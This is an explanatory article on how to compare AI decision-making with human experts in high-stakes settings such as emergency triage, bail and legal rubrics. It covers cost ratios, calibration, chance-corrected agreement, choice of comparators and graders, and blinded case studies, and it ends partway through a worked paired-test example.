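# Judging AI decisions against human experts in critical situations, and correcting the faults found

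## What makes a decision good, and what is being compared

Hospitals, courts and carmakers use AI systems to make decisions, or to advise the people who make them, where an error can kill someone, deprive them of liberty or lose a great deal of money. Researchers can measure whether such a system decides better or worse than the experts who would otherwise decide, using methods that psychologists and physicians began developing in the mid-twentieth century. The same measurements show where a system makes consistent errors, which is the first step in correcting it. But the result of the comparison depends heavily on what counts as a good decision and on exactly which decision-makers are compared.

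A prediction states how likely something is, for instance that a patient with chest pain has a 15% chance of a heart attack. A decision is a choice of what to do about it, such as admitting the patient or sending them home, and the outcome is what then happens. Many professionals make predictions in order to decide. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, mention judges who estimate whether a defendant will offend again before ruling on bail, and doctors who estimate whether a comatose patient will recover before deciding whether to extend life support. The two steps can fail separately, since a doctor may judge the risk correctly and still respond to it badly. Many tests of AI cover only the first step. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning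 tasks*, had physicians and a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) diagnose the same emergency patients. They caution that emergency staff mostly decide who needs care first, where each patient should go and what to do right away, which is different from diagnosing accurately.

A good decision can end badly. Suppose 200 patients each have a 0.5% chance of a heart attack, so that on average one of them will have one. Suppose also that admitting all 200 would do more harm, through needless procedures and occupied beds, than missing that one heart attack. A doctor who sends them all home then makes a good decision each time, including for the patient who has the heart attack. An investigator who reviews only that patient's case learns almost nothing about the doctor's judgment. To assess it, the investigator needs to review many cases and check what the doctor could have known at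 the time.

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport questioned whether frequencies in a group bear on a single person. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of doing so, because he will either reoffend or not for reasons in his own life. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) pairs this argument with a reply from the epidemiologist Bradford Hill. If every patient were unique in that sense, Hill argued, neither statistics nor a doctor's experience with past patients would be any guide to the next one. Hill's reply seems right, but it leaves open whether a particular table of frequencies fits the case at hand, which is usually the harder question.

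A situation is critical when errors are costly, time is short, information is missing and the consequences are hard to undo. Few situations have all four features to the same degree. A bail hearing is less hurried than a cardiac arrest, for example, but a week in jail can't be undone. Missing information alone makes a large difference. In the 79 emergency cases that Brodeur and colleagues studied at a Boston hospital, two experienced physicians named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 54% and 48% of cases when given only what staff knew at triage, the first sorting of patients on arrival. When given what staff knew at admission to a ward or intensive care, they reached 76% and 68%. A comparison that gives both the AI and the physicians the complete file therefore tests an easier task than triage.

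### The three systems

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, distinguish three ways of deciding that a study can compare: a person decides without the AI ("human alone"), the system's output is the decision ("AI alone"), or a person sees the output and then decides ("human with AI"). Human with AI can do worse than either of the other two, because a person can ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

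Their own trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. The recommendation in each case is based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score that a formula computes from age and criminal history. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, and analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data. The judge departed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing it to the judge raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not measurably change the share of wrong decisions. The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, with or without the recommendation, mainly by demanding bail from people who would not have been arrested again. This last comparison needs special methods, because nobody observes how a person who had to post bail would have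 behaved if released without it.

### Counting errors and pricing them

Judging whether one system did worse than another requires counting two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to act on a case that needed action, and a false alarm is action on a case that did not. Sensitivity is the share of cases needing action that the decider catches. Specificity is the share of cases not needing action that the decider leaves alone.

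In an invented but realistic example, 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack. The doctors have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, while the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%.

| | Doctors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks caught, of 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms, among 900 without a heart attack | 90 | 180 |
| Rightly left alone | 810 | 720 |
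| Share of all decisions that are correct | 89% | 81% |

The doctors are much more accurate than the AI, but accuracy treats a missed heart attack and an unnecessary night in hospital as equally bad. It also gives absurd results when the dangerous condition is rare. A rule that sends everyone home misses every heart attack, yet it is right about 900 of these 1,000 patients, so its accuracy is 90%, higher than that of the doctors or the AI.

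The remedy is to weight each miss by how much worse it is than a false alarm. If one miss is as bad as *c* false alarms, where *c* is called the cost ratio, the doctors' errors total 20*c* + 90 and the AI's total 10*c* + 180. The AI has ten fewer misses but ninety more false alarms, so the totals are equal when *c* is 9. At a ratio of 5 the doctors are the better choice (190 against 230), and at a ratio of 20 the AI is (380 against 490). Most people would consider a missed heart attack much worse than nine needless admissions, and for them the AI is the better choice even though it is less accurate.

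The break-even point also depends on how common heart attacks are among the patients. If only 20 of the 1,000 had a heart attack, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the AI would avoid two misses and add 98 false alarms. A miss would then have to be more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm for the AI to be worth using. For this reason alone, a result from a specialist chest-pain unit may not apply to a general practice.

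The doctors' and the AI's figures in the example are mirror images. This pattern might appear if both were equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones but the AI had a lower threshold for admission. The doctors might then match the AI by becoming more cautious. A single pair of sensitivity and specificity figures cannot show whether a difference comes from skill or caution, so a careful study examines how the figures change as the threshold changes.

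The result of a real comparison can also depend on the measure used. When Brodeur and colleagues graded written clinical reasoning on standard training cases, OpenAI's o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses, against 28 of 80 for senior physicians. Because accuracy doesn't reflect how severe an overlooked illness is, they also counted how many must-not-miss diagnoses appeared on the list of possible diagnoses at triage. The model had no statistically significant lead over the physicians on that measure.

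No dataset contains the cost ratio, and people can reasonably disagree about it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate which ratios would favour which system. In their trial, the judge did better than the formula alone when an unnecessary bail demand counted at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The formula did not come out ahead at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

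Sometimes the ratio can be worked out from a rule that people already follow. Suppose a patient's chance of a heart attack is *p*, and a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm. Sending the patient home has an expected loss of *p* × *c*, and admission has one of 1 − *p*, so admission is better once *p* exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). Medical Algorithms' *protocol for evaluating patients with chest pain in the emergency department* has doctors admit patients to coronary care when the probability is 7% or higher, which implies accepting about 13 false alarms to avoid one miss. At that ratio, the AI in the example would be the right choice, though not by a wide margin.

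Combining physicians' judgements with a computer-derived chart helped in an early study of chest pain. *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients*, from 1982, describes a flow chart of nine clinical factors. Researchers derived it by computer from 482 patients at one hospital and tested it on 468 at another. The chart did as well as the physicians. A rule that combined the chart with the physicians' judgements kept their sensitivity and raised specificity from 67% to 77%. However, the researchers did the combining, and physicians using the chart themselves might have used it less well.

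### Calibration, systematic error and noise

A 7% threshold works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated system gives 20%, about 20% turn out positive. If the system gives 6% to patients whose true risk is 12%, doctors who follow the threshold will send home people they meant to admit.

The choice of score can reward calibration. Recht uses the Brier score as an illustration. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, and lower scores are better. In a group where 20% have the disease, a forecaster who gives everyone 20% scores 0.16 on average, compared with 0.25 for giving everyone 50% and 0.20 for giving everyone zero. No other number does better than the true rate, so an honest forecast is also the best strategy. But calibration alone is not enough.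 A system that gave all 1,000 chest-pain patients a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide whom to admit.

Errors in such estimates can be systematic or noisy. Systematic error, or bias, goes in the same direction across a kind of case or a group of people. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case, whether by different deciders or by one decider on different days. Suppose a patient's true risk is 10%. Three doctors read the chart and estimate 4%, 9% and 17%, while an AI estimates 6% every time. Averaging the doctors' estimates gives the correct 10%, but averaging the AI's repeated estimates still gives 6%. Noise still does harm, because with a threshold of 7%, whether this patient goes home or stays depends on which doctor is on duty, while the AI sends home every patient like this one.

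Experts are noisier than they tend to think. Even in the fairly narrow task of grading o1-preview's lists of possible diagnoses against the known answer, the two physicians in the study by Brodeur and colleagues agreed on only 120 of 143 cases and had to discuss the rest. Software can have less noise and more uniform bias. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, an openly available language model, on the bail cases, and set it to return the same answer to the same prompt, which removed the noise between runs. The model was still harsher than the judge. It made many more unnecessary bail demands with no statistically clear reduction in misses, so a preference for caution does not justify its harshness. This kind of bias can also affect one group of people more than another, which an overall error rate will not show.

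### Meehl, Ledley and Lusted

Formal comparisons of experts and formulas go back at least to 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 factors were favourable. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided.

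Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, generalised such contests in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* by asking whether an expert's judgment or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. In all but one of the roughly 20 studies he found, the formula did at least as well as the expert, and a later correction turned the exception into a tie. In one of these studies, college counsellors predicted first-year grades from interviews, questionnaires and a battery of tests. An equation using only an aptitude score and high-school grades predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert, even though the experts usually had more information.

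This is a strong record, but it depends on how the comparisons were set up. Recht points out that Meehl's contests had a short list of possible outcomes, data in a form that a formula could use, and scoring by averages. Under those rules, the best possible prediction for people with identical data is the rate of the outcome among them, as in the Brier example, so a good statistical method can hardly lose. Meehl recognized that an expert may know something the formula leaves out. If a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, a person who knows that the professor broke a leg this week will rightly ignore it. Meehl's answer, which still holds up well, was to count how often experts are right when they declare an exception. The record also describes the overall pattern across studies, so it doesn't justify assuming that a given formula beats a given judge, and in Dane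 County the formula did not.

In medicine, by contrast, Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* in 1959 for testing medical computing on difficult diagnostic cases, and Brodeur and colleagues credit them with the standard the field has used since. The usual source of cases became the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since the 1920s. Mass General's *History of the MGH Case Records* explains that at each conference a guest physician tries to deduce the diagnosis of a real, anonymous patient from the history and the first test results. By 2024, o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of 143 such cases, and Brodeur and colleagues considered the 1959 challenge met.

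However, hard cases are not always critical ones. Ledley and Lusted (1959) wrote in *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* that much work remained in trying their methods "under practical conditions". Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* that the conference cases are teaching cases, which editors have curated and packed with information. They gave 377 of these cases to OpenAI's o3 one event at a time. After the first event, when an emergency doctor often has to act, o3's list of diagnoses included the right one in only 27% of cases. By the fifth event, its accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points.

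## Choosing the human experts and the standard of correctness

Before gathering data, researchers make two choices that often determine the result. They choose which people to compare the AI with, called the comparator, and what to treat as the correct answer, called the reference standard.

### Which people, under which conditions

In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence versus 263 pediatric clinicians for childhood exanthems*, Gençeli, Metin Akcan and colleagues (2026) gave 263 paediatric clinicians and three AI systems the same 61 multiple-choice cases of childhood rashes, each with a photograph and clinical details. The median score was 41 for residents, who are still training in the specialty, and 46 for specialists. ChatGPT scored 53, Gemini 50 and Microsoft Copilot 44. Copilot therefore scored above the typical resident but below the typical specialist, and just below the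 typical fourth-year resident, who scored 45.

Most studies of this kind use only one to five clinicians, so the result can depend on who took part. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a study of how to choose the right scan for a patient, used two radiology residents. The first-year resident got every element right in 19% of cases and the third-year resident in 80%, while GPT-5 Thinking did so in 76%. If the study had used only the first-year resident, it would have reported that the model was far more accurate and missed that the third-year resident did about as well as the model.

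The choice of human comparison group can also change the conclusion drawn from a whole literature. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled 83 studies of generative AI. According to *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, which summarises their results, the AI was about as accurate as non-expert physicians and 15.8 percentage points less accurate than experts. The same data could therefore fairly be reported as showing that AI matches physicians or that it does worse than them, depending on which physicians are meant. Those models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

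The right comparator is usually whoever would make the decision without the AI. Copilot's 44 might be an improvement on a ward that a resident covers alone at night, but it would be worse in a clinic where a specialist sees every child. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) accordingly compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases written in Kenya. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about people in general, but it would be nearly useless for deciding who should triage emergency patients.

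Even within one profession, the standard could be the average expert, the best expert or a group. About a quarter of the specialists in the rash study scored 50 or more, so Gemini beat the typical specialist but not all of them. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, sets a higher standard by using the best of at least two experts' attempts at each task as the human score. If two experts each solve 60% of tasks and fail independently, at least one of them succeeds on 84% of tasks. But someone who hired only one of them would still get 60%, because nobody knows in advance whose attempt will be better.

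A panel is a fair comparator where a group makes the decision in practice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining the diagnoses of more physicians raises accuracy, with the largest gains in small groups. On a yes/no question, three physicians who are each right 80% of the time and err independently would reach a correct majority in almost 90% of cases. Real physicians share training and therefore some mistakes, so the gain is smaller. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, used the majority answer among respondents on Medscape, a website for health professionals, as the human result on 1,426 questions. This has the advantage of combining many people's answers, but people answering an online quiz probably try less hard than a doctor with a patient.

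The conditions experts work under matter as much as their qualifications. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, repeat a question, look up a dose and phone a colleague. Researchers often remove these options so that the human and the AI have identical input, and critics disputed the physician baseline in Microsoft's 2025 diagnostic study partly for that reason. Identical input gives a clean test of reasoning from a written case, but a hospital deciding whether to use the system needs to know how doctors and the AI perform with the information and resources they would have in practice. Restricting the input can also hurt the AI. In earlier work by Gençeli and colleagues, accuracy was as low as 30.6% when models were given only images, while ChatGPT reached 86.9% when it was also given clinical findings.

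*TasteVal* controls for effort unusually well. Its organisers paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field before starting, and set equal limits on time and computing. They also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This keeps human and AI performance separate, but experts work without AI in fewer and fewer workplaces.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. These details are useful in any comparison between AI and human experts. In some fields the baseline is a statistic, such as the rate of crashes that police record, and it is equally useful to know which events the statistic leaves out.

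### Outcomes, tests and panels

Later outcomes are the reference standard that depends least on opinion. If a patient whom the AI would have sent home has a heart attack that night, experts don't need to judge whether the danger was real. But outcomes take time to observe and depend partly on luck, and the decision itself can change them. For example, a patient may do well because a doctor was right to worry and treated them early. Some outcomes are never observed, as in the bail cases.

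Definitive tests, such as a blood culture or a biopsy, give an answer sooner and depend less on luck. However, doctors mostly order them for patients they already suspect are ill, so a study that includes only tested patients leaves out many of the cases that everyone overlooked. Someone also has to interpret the result. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found marked variation in diagnosing pneumonia, breast cancer and psychiatric conditions. Many studies combine several kinds of evidence. For the rash cases, the reference diagnosis came from symptoms and laboratory results, with blood tests for antibodies, tissue samples and the agreement of two specialists where needed, so some of the 61 diagnoses are presumably more certain than others.

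Many decisions can't be checked against a test or a clear outcome. For example, no laboratory test can establish whether a patient should have waited ten minutes or an hour. The usual solution is a panel of experts, who can judge the decision by what was known at the time rather than by how it turned out. But experts disagree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Discussion or a majority vote can reduce this noise, but not a bias that most of the panel shares.

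### Why agreement cannot prove superiority

Suppose a study of a yes/no decision uses an expert as its reference standard, and the expert is right 90% of the time. An AI is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the expert's. Both are right in 85.5% of cases and both are wrong in 0.5%, so they agree in 86%, and the study will report 86% accuracy for an AI that is better than the expert. A perfect AI would score 90%, because every error by the expert would count against it. An AI that copied the expert, errors included, would score 100%, although it would be right only 90% of the time.

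If the errors are not independent, the score is even less informative. A score of 86% against this expert is compatible with any true accuracy from 76% to 96%. The accuracy is 76% if the AI is wrong whenever the two disagree, and 96% if the AI is right in every case the expert gets wrong but makes its own mistakes in another 4% of cases. No score against this expert can show that the AI is better than the expert. Showing that requires a more accurate reference, such as a definitive test, or a separate panel that reviews the disagreements without knowing who gave which answer.

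Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa tries to remove. Suppose two doctors each admit 30 of 100 patients and agree on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 30 patients at random, they would on average have both admitted 9 and both sent home 49, and so agreed on 58. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

(80 − 58) / (100 − 58) = 0.52

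A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For ordered ratings, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level one.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used this measure on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Twenty-five physicians had rated the patients' urgency at arrival on a five-level scale, consulting a senior colleague when unsure. The researchers later gave seven language models the patients' recorded ages, symptoms and any vital signs, and compared the models' ratings with the physicians'.

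| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

Gemini chose the same level as the physician only slightly more often than GPT-5 Instant did, but its ratings rose and fell with the physicians' ratings much more closely. This difference shows up in kappa but not in the rate of exact agreement.

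Nedos and colleagues conclude that none of the models is reliable enough to triage alone, since none exceeded a kappa of 0.80, their threshold for strong agreement. The conclusion may be right, but this evidence can't establish it. They count every disagreement as the model's error. Nobody followed the patients up, and the study reports no second, independent rating of the same patients, so we can't tell what kappa two physicians would have reached. In the yes/no example above, if half the cases are truly positive and the expert errs equally often in both directions, even a perfect AI would have a kappa of only 0.80, and a second expert as good as the first would have 0.64. Errors in the physicians' ratings also limit kappa on a five-level scale, though the exact limit is different. The huge sample makes the estimate precise, between 0.457 and 0.476 for DeepSeek, but it doesn't raise that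 limit or make the physicians' ratings more correct.

The physicians saw the patients while the models had only text, sometimes without vital signs, so some of the disagreement probably reflects missing information. But the researchers also excluded cases where a model's output was unusable, which favored the models. This removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's cases, which a hospital would have had to treat as failures.

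The study does show that these 2025 models would have triaged differently from the physicians, on average rating patients as more urgent. GPT-5 Instant also recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians admitted. If the model was right, more than three-quarters of those admissions were unnecessary, which is hard to believe. Agreement with experts is therefore useful for finding systems that are much less accurate than the experts, but it is a poor way to rank those that are about as good.

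### Written rubrics

Because legal advice can't be scored by whether it matches a single label, researchers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) built rubrics for 1,100 law and finance questions with the help of 182 professionals. Contributors in law had law degrees, and those in finance had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. Each wrote questions from their working life and, for every question, 10 to 30 yes/no criteria with weights from −10 for a severe error to +10 for an essential point. A second expert reviewed and edited the work. In a final check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as sound.

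One question is how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock without a forced sale. An answer earns 10 points for defining the liquidity ratio correctly and 7 for recommending secured borrowing arranged in advance. The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric had criteria worth +10, +7, +3 and −8, the last for an error, an answer that earned the 10 and the 3 but made the error would score (10 + 3 − 8)/20, or 0.25. The weights are cost ratios in another form, and the experts set them separately for each question.

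A rubric makes the standard explicit, so a critic can dispute a particular criterion instead of a panel's overall impression. But its criteria cover what its author thought of, so a good answer that takes a different approach may lose points. The 93.9% figure shows that other experts accepted the criteria they were shown, which is easier than independently writing the same ones.

Rubrics also depend on the country where they are used. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), physicians adapted 79 health consultations, with 1,022 criteria, from an international test to Japanese drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers. Compared with a plain translation, the adaptation reversed 17.7% of the verdicts on modified criteria, while simply grading again reversed 7.3%. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a rubric can misjudge many individual answers without much effect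 on the ranking.

In early December 2026, Muse Spark 1.3 led Scale Labs' PRBench law leaderboard with 61.2 out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models available, scored 43.1, below the 48.6 of OpenAI's much older o3. Either the newer model gives worse legal advice or the rubrics reward something besides quality, such as the number of relevant points an answer includes. The second explanation seems likelier, though the scores alone can't confirm it. The scores also don't show how any model compares with human lawyers, because Akyürek and colleagues scored only chat models.

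### Automated graders

Scoring 20 models three times each on PRBench's 19,356 criteria takes more than a million verdicts, too many for experts to give. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, as the grader. They first had it and two experts grade the same answers to 101 tasks. The grader's average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60 with the experts, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. Scale Labs reports the raw agreement as 80.2% and 79.6%. The grader is thus a reasonable stand-in for another expert, but it disagrees with the experts on about one verdict in five and may well repeat their mistakes.

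High agreement can also be nearly meaningless. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compares five graders with physicians on 6,853 verdicts. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of them, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Reporting agreement separately for criteria that physicians marked as met and as not met solves this problem. In that test, GPT-5 was too strict, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. Leniency is usually worse for critical decisions because it lets dangerous answers pass.

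A grader that judges completeness well may still judge the safety of a treatment poorly, so graders need to be checked on each criterion separately. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the graders helped little. The choice of experts also matters. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, checks its graders on 82,500 verdicts against two separate groups of experts, which shows whether a grader has only learned the habits of one group.

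Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, recommend checking that the experts agree with one another before testing the grader against them. Experts apply a written standard independently, and if they disagree too much, its writers revise it. The grader is then tested on new cases against the experts' settled verdicts. In a trial on the sources that chatbots cite for news, a grader built on the experts' standard identified poor sources with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two graders built without it. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because those two had to invent their own definition of a good source but were tested against the experts' definition. It does show that a capable model won't necessarily arrive at the experts' standard by itself. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, and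 that an equally qualified panel might have set different targets.

Checking automated graders against each other costs less than checking them against experts, but DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that graders can agree and still be wrong, for instance because they share a bias. They propose having experts grade without seeing the automated scores, and keeping a grader only if its agreement with the experts is indistinguishable from the experts' agreement with each other. This standard can be low when the experts often disagree. The physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts (kappa 0.51), so a grader could pass there while contradicting each physician on almost a quarter of the verdicts.

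## Running a blinded comparison on the same cases

Once researchers have chosen the comparator and the reference standard, they give the same cases to the AI and the human experts, and graders score the answers without knowing who wrote them. Small choices in this process can shift the result by several percentage points. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) is one of the better comparisons of this kind. The published version covers 76 emergency patients, three fewer than the 2024 preprint, so its percentages differ slightly.

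### Sampling cases and checking for memorised answers

The cases should be a random sample, or an unbroken series, of those the system would face in use. Researchers who pick cases by hand tend to pick interesting ones with clear answers. Brodeur and colleagues drew 80 patients at random from two weeks of arrivals at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, but only from those the hospital later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. Because the sample excluded patients who were sent home, the study can't show how well the AI or the doctors recognise a patient with nothing seriously wrong, which is a large part of emergency work.

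The cases and their answers may also have been in a language model's training data, a problem called contamination. The best protection is to use cases that were never public. The emergency experiment's use of hospital records is therefore a major strength. For published cases, researchers can compare the model's accuracy before and after the date on which its training data ends. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose training data ended in October 2023, included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published before that date and 73.5% of those published after.

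Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference between the two figures (p = 0.59). But the percentages correspond to 87 of 109 older cases and 25 of 34 newer ones. With so few newer cases, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +23 percentage points. The check makes wholesale memorisation unlikely, but it could easily have missed a ten-point benefit from memorisation. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, takes a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, and thinks only a prospective study, which collects new cases as they arise, would settle the matter.

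### Giving both sides the same record and hiding who answered

In the emergency experiment, two OpenAI models (o1 and GPT-4o) and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) each proposed diagnoses at three stages. At triage they had the patient's age, sex and main complaint, the nurse's note and the first vital signs. At the second stage they had the emergency doctor's findings, laboratory results and imaging reports, and at the third the notes written on admission to the ward or intensive care. These later notes included the treating doctors' own assessments, so the models and the physicians were partly reading someone else's diagnosis, which may be one reason the gap between them narrowed.

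The two physicians were internal medicine specialists, not emergency doctors, and they never saw the patients. They are a fair benchmark for a second opinion based on the records, but less fair as stand-ins for emergency room staff.

Hiding whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer takes some effort, because a doctor may write "PE" where a model writes "pulmonary embolism". Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the diagnoses from each answer and a separate language model to spell out abbreviations. They then cut every answer to a ranked list of at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of the disguised lists with the originals and found one that the process had garbled, which the team corrected by hand. The limit of five matters as much as the disguise, because a longer list has more chances to contain the right answer.

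Researchers should also check the blinding by asking the graders to guess who wrote each answer. In the published study, one grader chose "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other grader's figures were 94.4% and 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues call the blinding successful, and for the second grader it clearly was. But if these are shares of all 911 lists, the first grader made about 150 guesses and got almost 140 right, so something revealed who wrote those lists. The problem affects only about a sixth of that grader's scores and probably didn't produce the main result. Even so, studies should report how often graders were right when they guessed.

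The two graders scored each list from 0 to 5 without conferring, and a 4 or 5 meant that it contained the right diagnosis or a very close one. They gave the same score to only 54% of lists (kappa 0.51) and settled the others by discussion. They had earlier worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including follow-up visits, so any mistake there carried over into the scores. In the preprint, three answers were missing, two from a physician and one from o1, and all three scored zero. That is fairer than leaving a model's failures out of the results, which happened in the Thessaloniki triage study.

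### The results of the six experiments

The share of emergency patients for whom each list contained the right or a very close diagnosis was as follows.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First evaluation by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead over the better physician was widest at triage, where information is scarcest and time is shortest, and nearly vanished by admission.

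The other five experiments used written cases, and the physicians' results came from earlier studies. The most quoted result from these experiments concerns the five Grey Matters cases, which are about what to do next for a patient. On these, o1-preview earned a median of 89% of the available points. The median was 34% for physicians with their usual reference works, 41% for physicians who could also use the older model GPT-4, and 42% for GPT-4 alone.

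Much of that gap may come from the scoring. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science*, allenlimd points out that the rubric mostly adds points and rarely subtracts them. One question, on how to investigate unexplained weight loss, has 22 items worth 19 points in total and no penalty for needless or wrong tests, so a model that lists everything will do well. In another experiment, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, and the graders still rated the plan "helpful".

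The objection is sound but probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long answers and scored less than half as much as o1-preview under the same rubric. According to the letter, different people graded the physicians, at a different time, which makes the exact size of the gap unreliable. In the emergency experiment, by contrast, the same graders scored everyone, and the limit of five diagnoses removed most of the advantage of a long list.

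On six diagnostic cases that have never been public, o1-preview scored a median of 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual resources. After adjusting for case difficulty, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the lead at 20 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 41, so it just missed statistical significance. The letter lists this among the tests where the AI's advantage is "small or absent", but 20 points isn't small, and six cases are too few to measure the lead well.

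The same problem affects the comparison on "cannot-miss" diagnoses (the most dangerous conditions) at triage, where the model's lead over the physicians was not significant either. The model identified a median of 92% of these diagnoses, but with only 18 cases, the study could have missed an appreciable difference in either direction.

The two remaining results concern skills used before a final diagnosis. In 136 of the journal's cases, the graders compared the next test o1-preview proposed with what the patient's doctors had done, and judged o1-preview's choice correct in 87.5%. In the other experiment, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five primary-care cases. Their estimates were much more scattered than o1-preview's. Overall, o1-preview was about as accurate as GPT-4, but its estimates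 after a test for reduced blood flow to the heart were far closer to the reference values than the clinicians' estimates were.

### What 76 patients can show

At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients and the better physician about 42, a lead of nine. Since both judged the same patients, it is natural to analyze the results in pairs. The evidence about which is better comes only from the patients whom one diagnosed correctly and the other got wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that there were 25 such patients.

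| | Physician right | Physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| o1 right | 34 | 17 |
| o1 wrong | 8 | 17 |

If o1 and this physician were equally good, each of the 25 disagreements would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 17 to 8, in either direction, would then occur about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). By the usual 5% standard, the study would not have shown that o1 was better. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results.

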